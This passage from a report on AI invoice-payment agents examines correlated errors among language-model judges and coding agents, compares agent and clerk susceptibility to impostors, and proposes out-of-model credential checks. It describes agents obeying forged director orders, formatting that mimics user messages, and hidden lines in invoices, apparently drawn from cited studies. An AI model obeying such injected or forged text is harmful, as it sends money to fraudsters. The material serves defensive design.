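where $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement. The invoice example gives (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.36. Unlike $\phi$, this measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that both hesitate between the same pair of options count as similar even if they end up choosing differently.

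For a panel of more than two judges, a common summary is the number of effective votes. If $k$ judges' errors all vary equally and every pair has correlation $\phi$, the variance of their average error is $1 + (k-1)\phi$ times what it would be under independence. By this standard, the panel is as informative as

$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges, where $\bar{\phi}$ is the mean over all pairs. This is the same calculation that reduced 500 trials of repeated wordings to about 51. For Kohli's panel it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

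The right measure depends on what the checker does. If the checker reads each invoice itself and a program compares its reading with the agent's, different errors show up as a disagreement and only identical ones get through. If the checker only approves or rejects the agent's work, a bad payment goes out whenever the checker fails to reject it, for any reason, so $\phi$ and the joint miss rate are enough.

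### Leaderboards and older models

The first large measurements used answers that public leaderboards had already collected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard, where each had answered 14,042 exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had been picking wrong options at random. The paper also compared 349 models on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Those models chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random.

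Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to people and models alike. But some pairs of models agreed unusually often compared with other pairs on the same questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Models from the same company shared more errors, and more accurate models also shared more errors, even after adjusting statistically for company and, on the Hugging Face data, for architecture.

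Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so the trend matters more than any single number.

### Panels of judges

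Kohli tested nine newer models from seven developers in a role closer to the checker's. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and the models disagreed with it on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs.

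A majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On 319 pairs all nine gave the same answer, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. A company that releases payments whenever all its checkers agree relies on this kind of unanimity.

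Rewording the question made almost no difference to the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. (Panels of human annotators, by Kohli's estimate, had about twice as many effective votes.)

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three collections of sentences as Kohli, with a panel of 32 models. By the same formula, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no better than Kohli's panel, though it was more than three times as large. Another panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes on a different task, deciding whether online comments were toxic.

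Li and colleagues also show that the count depends on what the panel is used for. For reproducing the range of opinions among human readers, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. The count was 4.2 to 6.5 when it was based on how varied the models' departures from human opinion were. A payment is either correct or not, so the count of about two is the relevant one here.

The newest models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Although the three came from different companies, their mean error correlation was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they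 would have if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models were less accurate on the same pairs, at 66 per cent, but their errors correlated at only 0.20.

Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The panel of three frontier models had 1.41 effective votes and was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while the panel of five small models had 2.77 and was right 70.5 per cent of the time. A company shouldn't replace a good checker with a bad one to raise the number of effective votes, and neither figure alone is enough to choose a better panel.

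The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The result held when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

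Each of the three errors is a forecast minus the same outcome, though, and that alone makes them correlate. If two forecasters give every event a probability of about 50 per cent, varying independently with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and half of the events happen, their errors will correlate at 0.96 even though they share no blind spot. Spiro's figures suggest that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of their error, but the figures aren't comparable with Kohli's 0.391.

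### Shared errors in agents' work

Nearly all of these models answered one question at a time, without tools. An invoice agent works through several steps, and what it learns at one step can correct an earlier mistake or compound it. Kohli acknowledges that the correlation may differ on tasks with other forms of output, such as code review.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether agents make the same mistakes in their work. It repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The new study used coding agents built on 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. Ron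 and colleagues then ran all 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. At least two of the others failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to compute the smallest circle that encloses three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs from different vendors or in different languages often still failed on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

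Even so, voting reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority result, mean failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better ones could outvote. Also, of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that were perfect on their own. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting removes errors made by only one program but not those that several share.

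There is less evidence on agents that handle business data. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) followed agents on three models through tasks with files and databases, some of which contained irrelevant tables. Agents on all three models tried to use the irrelevant data. One such error was to multiply a price by a column that already held total revenue. An invoice agent could easily make the same mistake with a unit price and an invoice total. The study describes these failures but doesn't calculate how often they coincided, so it provides no value for $\phi$.

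Tool use might lower the correlation, because an agent can recheck an implausible result and two agents may take different routes to an answer. The same study attributes the success of its best model, DeepSeek V3.1, to noticing results such as an average age of zero and finding the cause. But the company's agents share instructions, supplier records and notes, which could give them the same wrong starting point. The interceptor programs are good evidence that shared errors can persist despite tool use, but a company can't apply a figure from any of these studies to its own payments.

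### Why the errors coincide

Overlapping training data is the obvious possible cause, because the large developers all train on much of the public internet. Spiro also mentions similar methods of tuning models on human feedback and the shared transformer architecture. The evidence for these causes is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Yet models from different developers are nearly as correlated as models from the same one. In Kohli's panel, the two same-developer pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the rest, and the three most correlated pairs were from different developers.

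This would make sense if the cause were something the whole industry shares, which could be the data, the methods or the test questions. To test one training method, Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and compared them as judges before and after. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so GRPO doesn't seem to produce shared errors by itself, at least in models of that size.

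Agents' errors may well be correlated because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that two agents never misread a clear invoice and that each misreads half of the blurred ones, independently of the other. If one invoice in 20 is blurred, each agent misreads 2.5 per cent of all invoices, and both misread 1.25 per cent, which is 20 times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all invoices. The correlation $\phi$ is 0.49 across all invoices but zero among the blurred ones.

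Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, then measured the correlation that remained between language models. It was much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs.

In this method, a question's difficulty depends on how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the method will classify the questions in it as hard and report no excess correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this. When they included only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to resemble each other, the correlation became indistinguishable from noise, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They say these two experiments alone can't settle which explanation is right.

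Other studies measured difficulty differently and found that it mattered less. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators, which explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved on the main set of sentences. But a sentence that people find easy may still be hard for every language model. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors, and accounting for this hardly changed the correlation among the frontier models on RewardBench.

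Which account is correct affects the remedy but not the company's losses, since a bad payment goes out whenever both agents miss it. If blurred scans are the cause, the company can send them to a clerk or ask for a better copy, and buying a checker from another vendor may help little. A blind spot specific to one model would be a better reason to change vendors.

Faulty answer keys could also inflate the numbers. When the key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer appear to have made the same mistake. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that reviewers flagged 374 of 5,984 questions, or 6.25 per cent, in MMLU, the question set behind the Helm figures. The distortion is worst for accurate models, because faulty questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose that 4 per cent of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and that two judges each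 make independent errors on 4 per cent of the questions. Both would score about 92 per cent, like the frontier models on RewardBench, and $\phi$ would be 0.46 even though the judges shared no weakness.

Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly flipping up to 10 per cent of the answers, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the small models, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. The correlation of 0.56 among the frontier models may therefore be too high, and only a review of the answers they missed together would show by how much.

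Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain all the shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent. When Kohli kept only the sentence pairs on which at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still had 2.67 effective votes. Ron and colleagues found the mistaken circle in the programs' own code.

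### Measuring one's own agents

The company needs test cases whose correct answers don't come from a language model. If a model supplies the answer key, it will mark errors it shares as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. Past payments that suppliers have since confirmed are a good source of cases. Bad payments are rare, so the tester will have to plant most of them: altered account numbers, credit notes with the minus sign at the end, duplicate invoices and blurred scans.

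She will need to test with more bad payments than the published studies might suggest. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, but the judges in that study were wrong about a third of the time, so each made about 64 errors. A checker that misses 5 per cent of bad payments would have to check about 1,300 of them to make as many errors.

Each case should start in a fresh session, with the company's real instructions and tools and a simulated bank. The checker should see every case twice, in separate sessions, once with only the original documents and once with the agent's finished work, as it would in normal use. If it misses more errors when it sees the agent's work, it is probably deferring to the agent. Running a second copy of the agent on the same cases shows how much a different model adds over asking the same one again.

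For every case, the tester uses the supplier records and the payment queue to judge whether each system was wrong, and records what the error was. Crashed runs go in a separate column. She then reads the joint failures by hand, checking whether the answer key is wrong before looking for the cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a similar manual step because a count of overlapping failures can't show whether failures that look different have the same root cause. For example, twenty missed credit notes might all come from one supplier's accounting software.

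Suppose that, out of 1,000 planted bad payments, one checker misses 50, another misses 40, and both miss 20. Independence would predict two joint misses. The formula gives

$$\phi = \frac{0.020 - 0.050 \times 0.040}{\sqrt{0.050 \times 0.950 \times 0.040 \times 0.960}} \approx 0.42$$

The second checker catches 96 per cent of all bad payments but only 60 per cent (30 of 50) of those the first checker missed. The 60 per cent figure is the one to use when deciding whether the second checker is worth its cost.

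The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 joint misses. A 95 per cent interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, and it should be wider if several misses come from the same supplier. To allow for this, the tester can recalculate the result on many random samples of suppliers, keeping each supplier's invoices together, and see how much it varies.

The planted cases will also contain far more blurred scans and odd layouts than the real mail. A mixture of easy and hard cases can produce a correlation by itself, so the tester should calculate the joint miss rate separately for each kind of bad payment, then weight each rate by how often that kind occurs in practice.

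## How these failures differ from human error

Clerks also pay impostors and misread credit notes. To judge whether its agents are better or worse than its staff, the company needs to know how people fail at the same work. The comparison also affects which safeguards it should choose, because companies designed most of their existing checks to catch human error.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

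The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), classified errors by how an action relates to what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a clerk reads an account number correctly but types two digits in the wrong order. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to phone the supplier after an interruption. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. For example, the clerk changes an account because she believes an email from the finance director is enough to authorize it. Reason treats violations separately because they are deliberate. The clerk commits one if she knows she is supposed to phone the supplier but skips the call because the afternoon's payments are late.

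Each type needs a different remedy. A form that asks for the account number twice will catch many slips, and a checklist helps with lapses. Neither helps much with a clerk who has misunderstood the rule or decided to ignore it.

Agents fit this scheme loosely, because it depends on intention. When an invoice agent misses a minus sign printed after the total, a reviewer can see the wrong amount in the log but can't tell whether the agent overlooked the sign or misinterpreted it. Something like a lapse occurs when the harness shortens the context and drops an earlier warning. Violations are the hardest to identify. GPT-4.1-mini seemed to commit one by obeying orders it had recognized as forged, but that result came from a flaw in Leong's scoring. A manager who asks a clerk why she skipped the phone call may get an honest answer, but an agent's explanation is more generated text, which may be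 as unreliable as its reports of what it has done.

### How often people obey an impostor

The false director's email is an example of what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a forged or stolen email account to get a business to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it, with losses averaging about $123,000 per complaint and totaling $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Among the crimes on the FBI's list, only investment fraud cost victims more.

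These totals cover only what victims reported. They omit the fraudulent emails people ignored, so they don't measure how often a clerk obeys one.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a 2025 paper by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent to 19,789 employees. Each employee received one a month for eight months in 2023. The share of recipients who clicked the link ranged from 1.8 per cent, for a message about an Outlook password, to 30.8 per cent, for one about the vacation policy, across the ten messages used. In the first month, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, and by the eighth, 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

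Clicking a link is a smaller step than changing a supplier's bank details, so people's click rates aren't directly comparable with the rates at which agents obeyed forged orders. But small changes to the message strongly affected how often both people and agents complied, and both were more likely to comply when the sender persisted.

### People who work apart share errors

Human errors also coincide, even when people work separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes the original 1986 missile-interceptor experiment, which Ron and colleagues later repeated with coding agents. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program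 only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs written far apart also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those tests too. If their failures had been unrelated, they would probably not have coincided even once.

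About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the points are in line at both zero and 180 degrees. Experience offered little protection, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

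A shared misconception didn't always lead to shared failures, though. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which was false at the precision their programs used. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

The agents' programs failed together on about a third as many inputs as the students' programs, although unrelated failures would have produced similar numbers in the two experiments. The students' results undermine the assumption that a group of people would naturally make unrelated errors. But the comparison doesn't establish that agents are more independent than people, because the specification had been public for decades when the agents attempted it, so their models may have seen solutions in training, and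 the students used the languages and tools of the 1980s.

### Are human panels twice as independent?

Kohli's comparison of human and model judges points the other way. On three collections of sentences, the numbers of effective votes were:

| Collection | Nine models | People | People ÷ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 5.79 | 2.7 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 4.78 | 2.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 4.03 | 1.6 |

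"About twice" is a fair summary of the last column, but the human panels in this table were simulated. A hundred annotators had labelled each item, and Kohli drew ten of those labels per item, treating the annotators as interchangeable. One simulated person's answers to two items might therefore come from different annotators.

This mixing breaks up personal habits. Suppose two clerks learned the job from the same manager, who taught them both to ignore a minus sign after the total. They will make the same error on every such credit note. If someone pools their answers with those of 98 other people and draws simulated clerks from the pool, no simulated pair will share the habit so consistently. The mixing barely changes the average correlation between people picked at random from the crowd, because the share of annotators who get each item wrong still reflects what they have in common. But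 a company's reviewers have the same employer, training and instructions, so the pooled figure probably makes them look more independent than they are.

The answer key could have a much larger effect. The key is the annotators' own majority answer, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, that misreading is scored as correct and the few who read it properly are marked wrong.

An invented example shows how far this could distort the comparison. Suppose that there are 100 questions with two possible answers. On 90 of them, each person has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The other ten are trick questions, and each person has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. If people otherwise answer independently, the correlation between two people's errors is the variance of the error rate across questions, divided by the variance of a single person's errors. With the true answers as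 the key, the average error rate is 0.18, and

$$\phi = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 - 0.18^2}{0.18 \times 0.82} \approx 0.39$$

which gives ten people about 2.2 effective votes. With the majority's answers as the key, the trick questions no longer stand out. Each person now seems to be wrong 10 per cent of the time on every question, $\phi$ falls to zero, and the same ten people have ten effective votes. Meanwhile, every model that answers the trick questions correctly gets the same ten marks against it, which raises the correlation among the models.

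It is unclear how far this applies to Kohli's data. The task is to say what a reader would infer from a sentence, so there is good reason to treat the majority's answer as correct. Kohli concedes that when annotators disagree, the most common answer may be a preference rather than a fact. A supplier's account number doesn't depend on what most people believe, so this should concern the company more than it would a linguist.

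The evidence about the models is stronger than the evidence about people. On RewardBench, whose answers don't come from those annotators, Kohli's nine models had 1.99 effective votes, even fewer than on the three sentence collections. But the human figures cover only those collections. Li and colleagues don't supply the missing human evidence, because they too simulated people by drawing labels independently from a pool.

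Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. That makes it plausible that models also share more errors, but variety in people's creative work doesn't show that they would misread different invoices. People may well err more independently than models on the company's work, but neither this study nor Kohli's supports the factor of two. The company could measure the difference by giving the same planted bad payments to several clerks, working separately, and calculating $\phi$ for them as it does for the agents.

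### Six points of comparison

People and agents obey impostors and share errors, but the failures begin, spread and end differently:

| Point | People | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | Believable messages, pressure, distraction | Believable messages, and formatting that imitates a trusted source | Mostly degree |
| Whether the same input fools everyone | The best phishing email caught 31% | Some forged notes worked every time on a given model | Degree between models, kind between copies |
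| Whether suspicion carries over | Yes, but it may fade within months | Only if something saves it | Kind |
| Actions before anyone notices | Not measured in the field study or experiments above | Up to 6,000 an hour in the example, by arithmetic | Degree |
| Fatigue and sanctions | Some evidence for both | None measured; argument from design | Kind |
| How a correction takes effect | Person by person, often weakly | In every copy at once, often narrowly | Kind |

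*Triggers.* A false claim of authority or a plausible reason can fool both people and agents. The vacation email that caught so many hospital staff appeared to come from their employer, and Leong's forged orders had official-looking headers. Formatting that imitates a user's message can also fool an agent, but a clerk would see only rubbish characters in the middle of an email. An agent reads a file's text, so a hidden line in an invoice can influence it even if a person reading the invoice wouldn't see the line. Asking a clerk whether a message looks suspicious is therefore a poor test of whether it will fool an agent.

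*The same input.* Even the best phishing email failed on more than two-thirds of the people who received it. The intraclass correlation, used earlier for repeated wordings, measures how far the wording alone determines the result. It was about 0.07 for the clicks that Ho and colleagues report and 0.97 for the false orders that Leong repeated on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were different, and other models were less consistent, but the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it.

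If a finance department had 200 clerks as susceptible as the hospital staff, the vacation email would fool about 62 of them, and any of the other 138 might warn the rest. If itused 200 copies of an agent whose response depends almost entirely on the text, the same email would fool nearly all of them or nearly none. People are not always the safer choice, though. An attacker who needs only one success would do well against them, since an email that fools 31 per cent of clerks has a 97 per cent chance of fooling at least one of any ten, if their responses are independent. Copies of an agent are the better target for an attacker who wants to repeat the same theft many times.

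Agents on the same model can still begin to behave differently as their notes and conversations accumulate, which may be why Doug and Mira gave different responses to the same request. A company that starts every case in a fresh session would remove much of this variation.

A clerk who catches an impostor will usually still be wary of them the next day, but the agent Ash no longer treated an impostor as suspect once the impostor opened a new channel. People's general wariness fades sooner. Ho and colleagues cite research in which people's gains on security quizzes were gone after four or five months, and another study in which the gains lasted one month. These studies did not measure how long people remember a particular impostor.

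Organisations often make up for people's limited memory by attaching a warning to something the next person will check. In March 2025, the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account after a home buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to it. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled the money. Nobody in Oregon had to remember the Missouri case. An agent could use such a record just as well if its software looked up the account before every payment.

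When agents share a misunderstanding, they can take many more wrong actions before anyone notices than one mistaken person would. Speed is only part of the reason. Suppose a group of agents takes 6,000 actions an hour. Two hundred clerks taking 30 actions an hour each would match that total, but if one clerk misunderstood a rule, only her 30 actions an hour would be at risk. If all the agents misunderstand it, all 6,000 are at risk. This is a difference of degree, since people following a faulty manual can also make the same mistake together.

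Neither the FBI's loss totals nor Leong's trials show how long an error lasts before someone finds it. Money can sometimes be recovered after the transfer. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion at stake in the 3,900 cases where it intervened. The rate for all fraud, including cases the team didn't take on, may be much lower.

Ho and colleagues cite several studies in which constant warnings caused stress or made people tired of security advice. They also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which emails warning of the consequences of failing future phishing simulations worked as well as training. Ho and colleagues think the emails helped mainly by reminding people about phishing, so it is unclear how much the threat itself contributed. Their own study can't settle this, because the hospital assured staff that the results would not affect their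 jobs.

An agent that starts each invoice in a new session should be as accurate on the ten-thousandth as on the first. During one long session, it may lose track of earlier details, somewhat as a tired person would, but a new session clears the accumulated text. An agent also has no salary or job to lose as a sanction for mistakes, and any threat in its instructions reaches it as text. That text might still change what the agent does, but an attacker can write a threat as easily as the owner can.

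The hospital study shows how slowly a correction can spread through a workforce. The study randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four received different kinds of training whenever they clicked, while the fifth saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was just 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. How recently staff had taken the annual security course had no significant effect.

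Most people received no training in any given month because they hadn't clicked that month's link. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of those who clicked formally completed the material. Ho and colleagues found that people who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but those people may have been more careful to begin with.

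The owner of 200 agents can change their shared instructions once, and every agent will have the new version in its next session, though the agents may not follow it. A correction may fix only one weakness, as Edelman and colleagues' retraining did, or make the agents easier to fool, as Leong's change of message format did to one model. A bad correction given to people would reach only those who paid attention, but one given to agents reaches all of them.

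The main differences in kind arise because a company can copy an agent exactly and start each copy with no history, neither of which it can do with a clerk. Where the difference is only of degree, companies can reasonably start with the checks they use on people. For example, phoning the supplier protects against an email from someone posing as a director, whether the email fools a clerk or an agent. But a rule that two people must approve a payment assumes that they may notice different things, so two copies of the same agent can satisfy the rule's wording without meeting its purpose.

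## Verifying identity and authority outside the model

A clerk can check an emailed request by phoning the supplier at a number the company already had on file, which even a convincing email can't change. A company can give its agents a similar check by having a conventional program verify who is asking. The program refuses any request without a credential, regardless of the name on the message or the model's assessment of it.

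A digital signature either matches the signer's key or it doesn't, so an impostor can't pass the check by rewording the message to sound more plausible. In Leong's trials, by contrast, a change of wording could take a model from never obeying a false order to always obeying one. The false director might still fool an invoice agent, but the agent would have no credential from the real director to pass on, so the supplier database would reject the change.

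The check has to control the action itself. If software verifies the sender and then only tells the model that the message is genuine, that assurance is just more text in the model's input, and an attacker can write similar text. Even a true assurance can do harm, as Mao and colleagues found when they proved to an orchestrator that its subagents' labels were genuine.

### One payment, step by step

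Suppose that a packaging supplier has sent an invoice for 3,200, for an order that the purchasing department placed last month. Preparing the payment could go like this:

1. A finance clerk logs in with a hardware key and starts the morning's run of payments. The company's login system issues a signed statement containing her account number.
2. The agent's harness proves which program it is, using a certificate that it received from the company's servers when it started.
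3. The harness sends both proofs to an authorisation server, a program that applies the company's rules about who may do what. The server finds that this agent may prepare payments for this clerk and issues a token, a short signed record that expires after five minutes.
4. The harness attaches the token to its request to the payment service, which checks the clerk, the agent, the action and the limit before it accepts the payment.

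The model's only role is to submit the payment request. The harness keeps the token and the keys out of the model's context, because the model may copy anything it can read into an email or a saved note.

The token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The company's authorisation server | The signature matches this server's key |
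| `sub` (subject) | Clerk's account 48213 | This person may order payments |
| `act` (actor) | invoice-agent-017 | This agent made the request |
| `aud` (audience) | payment-service | The token is for this service and no other |
| `authorization_details` | Prepare one payment; invoice 7731; supplier 2209; at most 3,200 | The request stays within these terms |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05, five minutes after issue | The time hasn't passed |
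| `jti` (token number) | A number that the server never reuses | Nobody has already used this token |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | The sender holds the matching private key |

The field names come from OAuth, a family of standards for giving programs limited access, and from the token format that most OAuth systems use. The last few rows are important because they limit what a thief can do with a copied token. If the token capped each payment at 5,000 but had no invoice number, token number or key, a thief could send ten requests a second for five minutes, making 3,000 payments worth up to 15 million in total.

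The limit of 3,200 must come from somewhere other than the agent. If the authorisation server copies the amount the agent requests, the payment service will compare the agent's reading with itself, and an agent that mistakes a credit note for an invoice will get a valid token to pay it. The purchase order is a better source, because another department wrote it before the invoice arrived.

Changing a supplier's bank details needs its own rule. The server could issue a token for that action only if a clerk has recorded a phone call to the supplier in a system that agents can't write to. An email from someone posing as a director might then persuade an agent to request the token, but the server would refuse the request if no call had been recorded.

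The clerk's account number in the token shows that she started the run, but not that she looked at invoice 7731. At 1,000 invoices an hour, she almost certainly didn't. For large payments, the company needs proof that a person approved each one. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* describes one attempt to provide this, an experimental specification from iProov. The specification ties a machine-readable record of a person's presence and approval to a single action.

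### Account numbers and certificates

Shapira and colleagues suggest checking a permanent user ID instead of a display name. This works on Discord because people have to log in before they can post under an ID. If anyone could send a message with someone else's ID, checking it would not verify the sender's identity.

Some systems record identifiers that anyone can send. An application that requests a token from Microsoft's login system gives a client ID, a long number meant to identify the application. Help Net Security's *Fake OAuth client IDs are helping attackers slip past sign-in logs* (2026) describes research by the security company Proofpoint on attackers who invent these numbers. One campaign, which surfaced in January 2026, used more than 700,000 invented IDs and reached over a million user accounts. Microsoft's logs recorded each false number as the application's ID and left the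 application's name blank, so alarms that count attempts against a named application could miss the whole campaign. A company that finds "invoice-agent-017" in a log should therefore check what proof of identity the system required before recording it.

Workload identity is the usual way for a running program, or workload, to prove what it is. Booth and colleagues name SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it, as one option for agents. SPIRE examines the machine and then the running process, checking details such as its system account or container image. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE gives the process a short-lived certificate with its name. The agent therefore doesn't need a stored password that could be stolen from its files.

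The certificate proves only that the process matches the registered description. It doesn't show whether the agent has just read a malicious line in an invoice, or which model a vendor is running at the other end of the connection. If the company starts all 200 agents from the same image under the same account, SPIRE may give them all the same name unless an administrator has registered something that tells them apart.

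### Combining the two proofs

In step 3, the harness exchanged the clerk's statement and its own certificate for a single token. This OAuth token exchange lets the payment service identify both the clerk and the harness from that token.

Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, uses a chain of token exchanges, which Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes for an agent acting on its own behalf. The agent belongs to a "blueprint", a template that holds the only credential. Software uses that credential to get a token for the particular agent, then uses the first token to get a second one, in the agent's name, for the target service.

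One blueprint can have up to 250 agents in each tenant (an organisation's own area of Microsoft's system), so all 200 invoice agents would fit under one. They would have separate names in the logs, but anyone who could add a credential to the blueprint could act as any of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) demonstrates such an attack. Using the account of a blueprint's owner, the tester added a secret to the blueprint, logged in as one of its agents, and used that agent's permissions to make the owner a Global Administrator, a role that Microsoft doesn't allow agents themselves to hold. That agent had an unusually dangerous permission. Microsoft blocks some dangerous permissions, but its system accepted 944 of the 1,041 permissions that Compass Security tried to give an agent, including six that the firm classes as dangerous.

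The company could use separate blueprints for agents that prepare payments and agents that change bank details, so that someone who takes over the first group doesn't also gain control of the second.

### Making a stolen token useless

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST points out that neither bearer tokens nor API keys (fixed passwords for programs) prove identity, and that people often leave them in configuration files, notes and logs. Agents could expose these credentials in the same way, since they write a lot of notes and logs.

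Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a key. The agent's harness generates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the harness uses the private key to sign a statement of the request type, the service's address and the time. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign that statement, so the payment service rejects the thief's request.

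NIST says this can prevent many token thefts, but not all. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can use the private key there, even if special hardware prevents copying it. DPoP's signed statement also omits the contents of the request, including the amount. If someone altered the amount on its way to the payment service, the signature would still be valid, and only the limit in the token would expose the change.

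### Tools and outside agents

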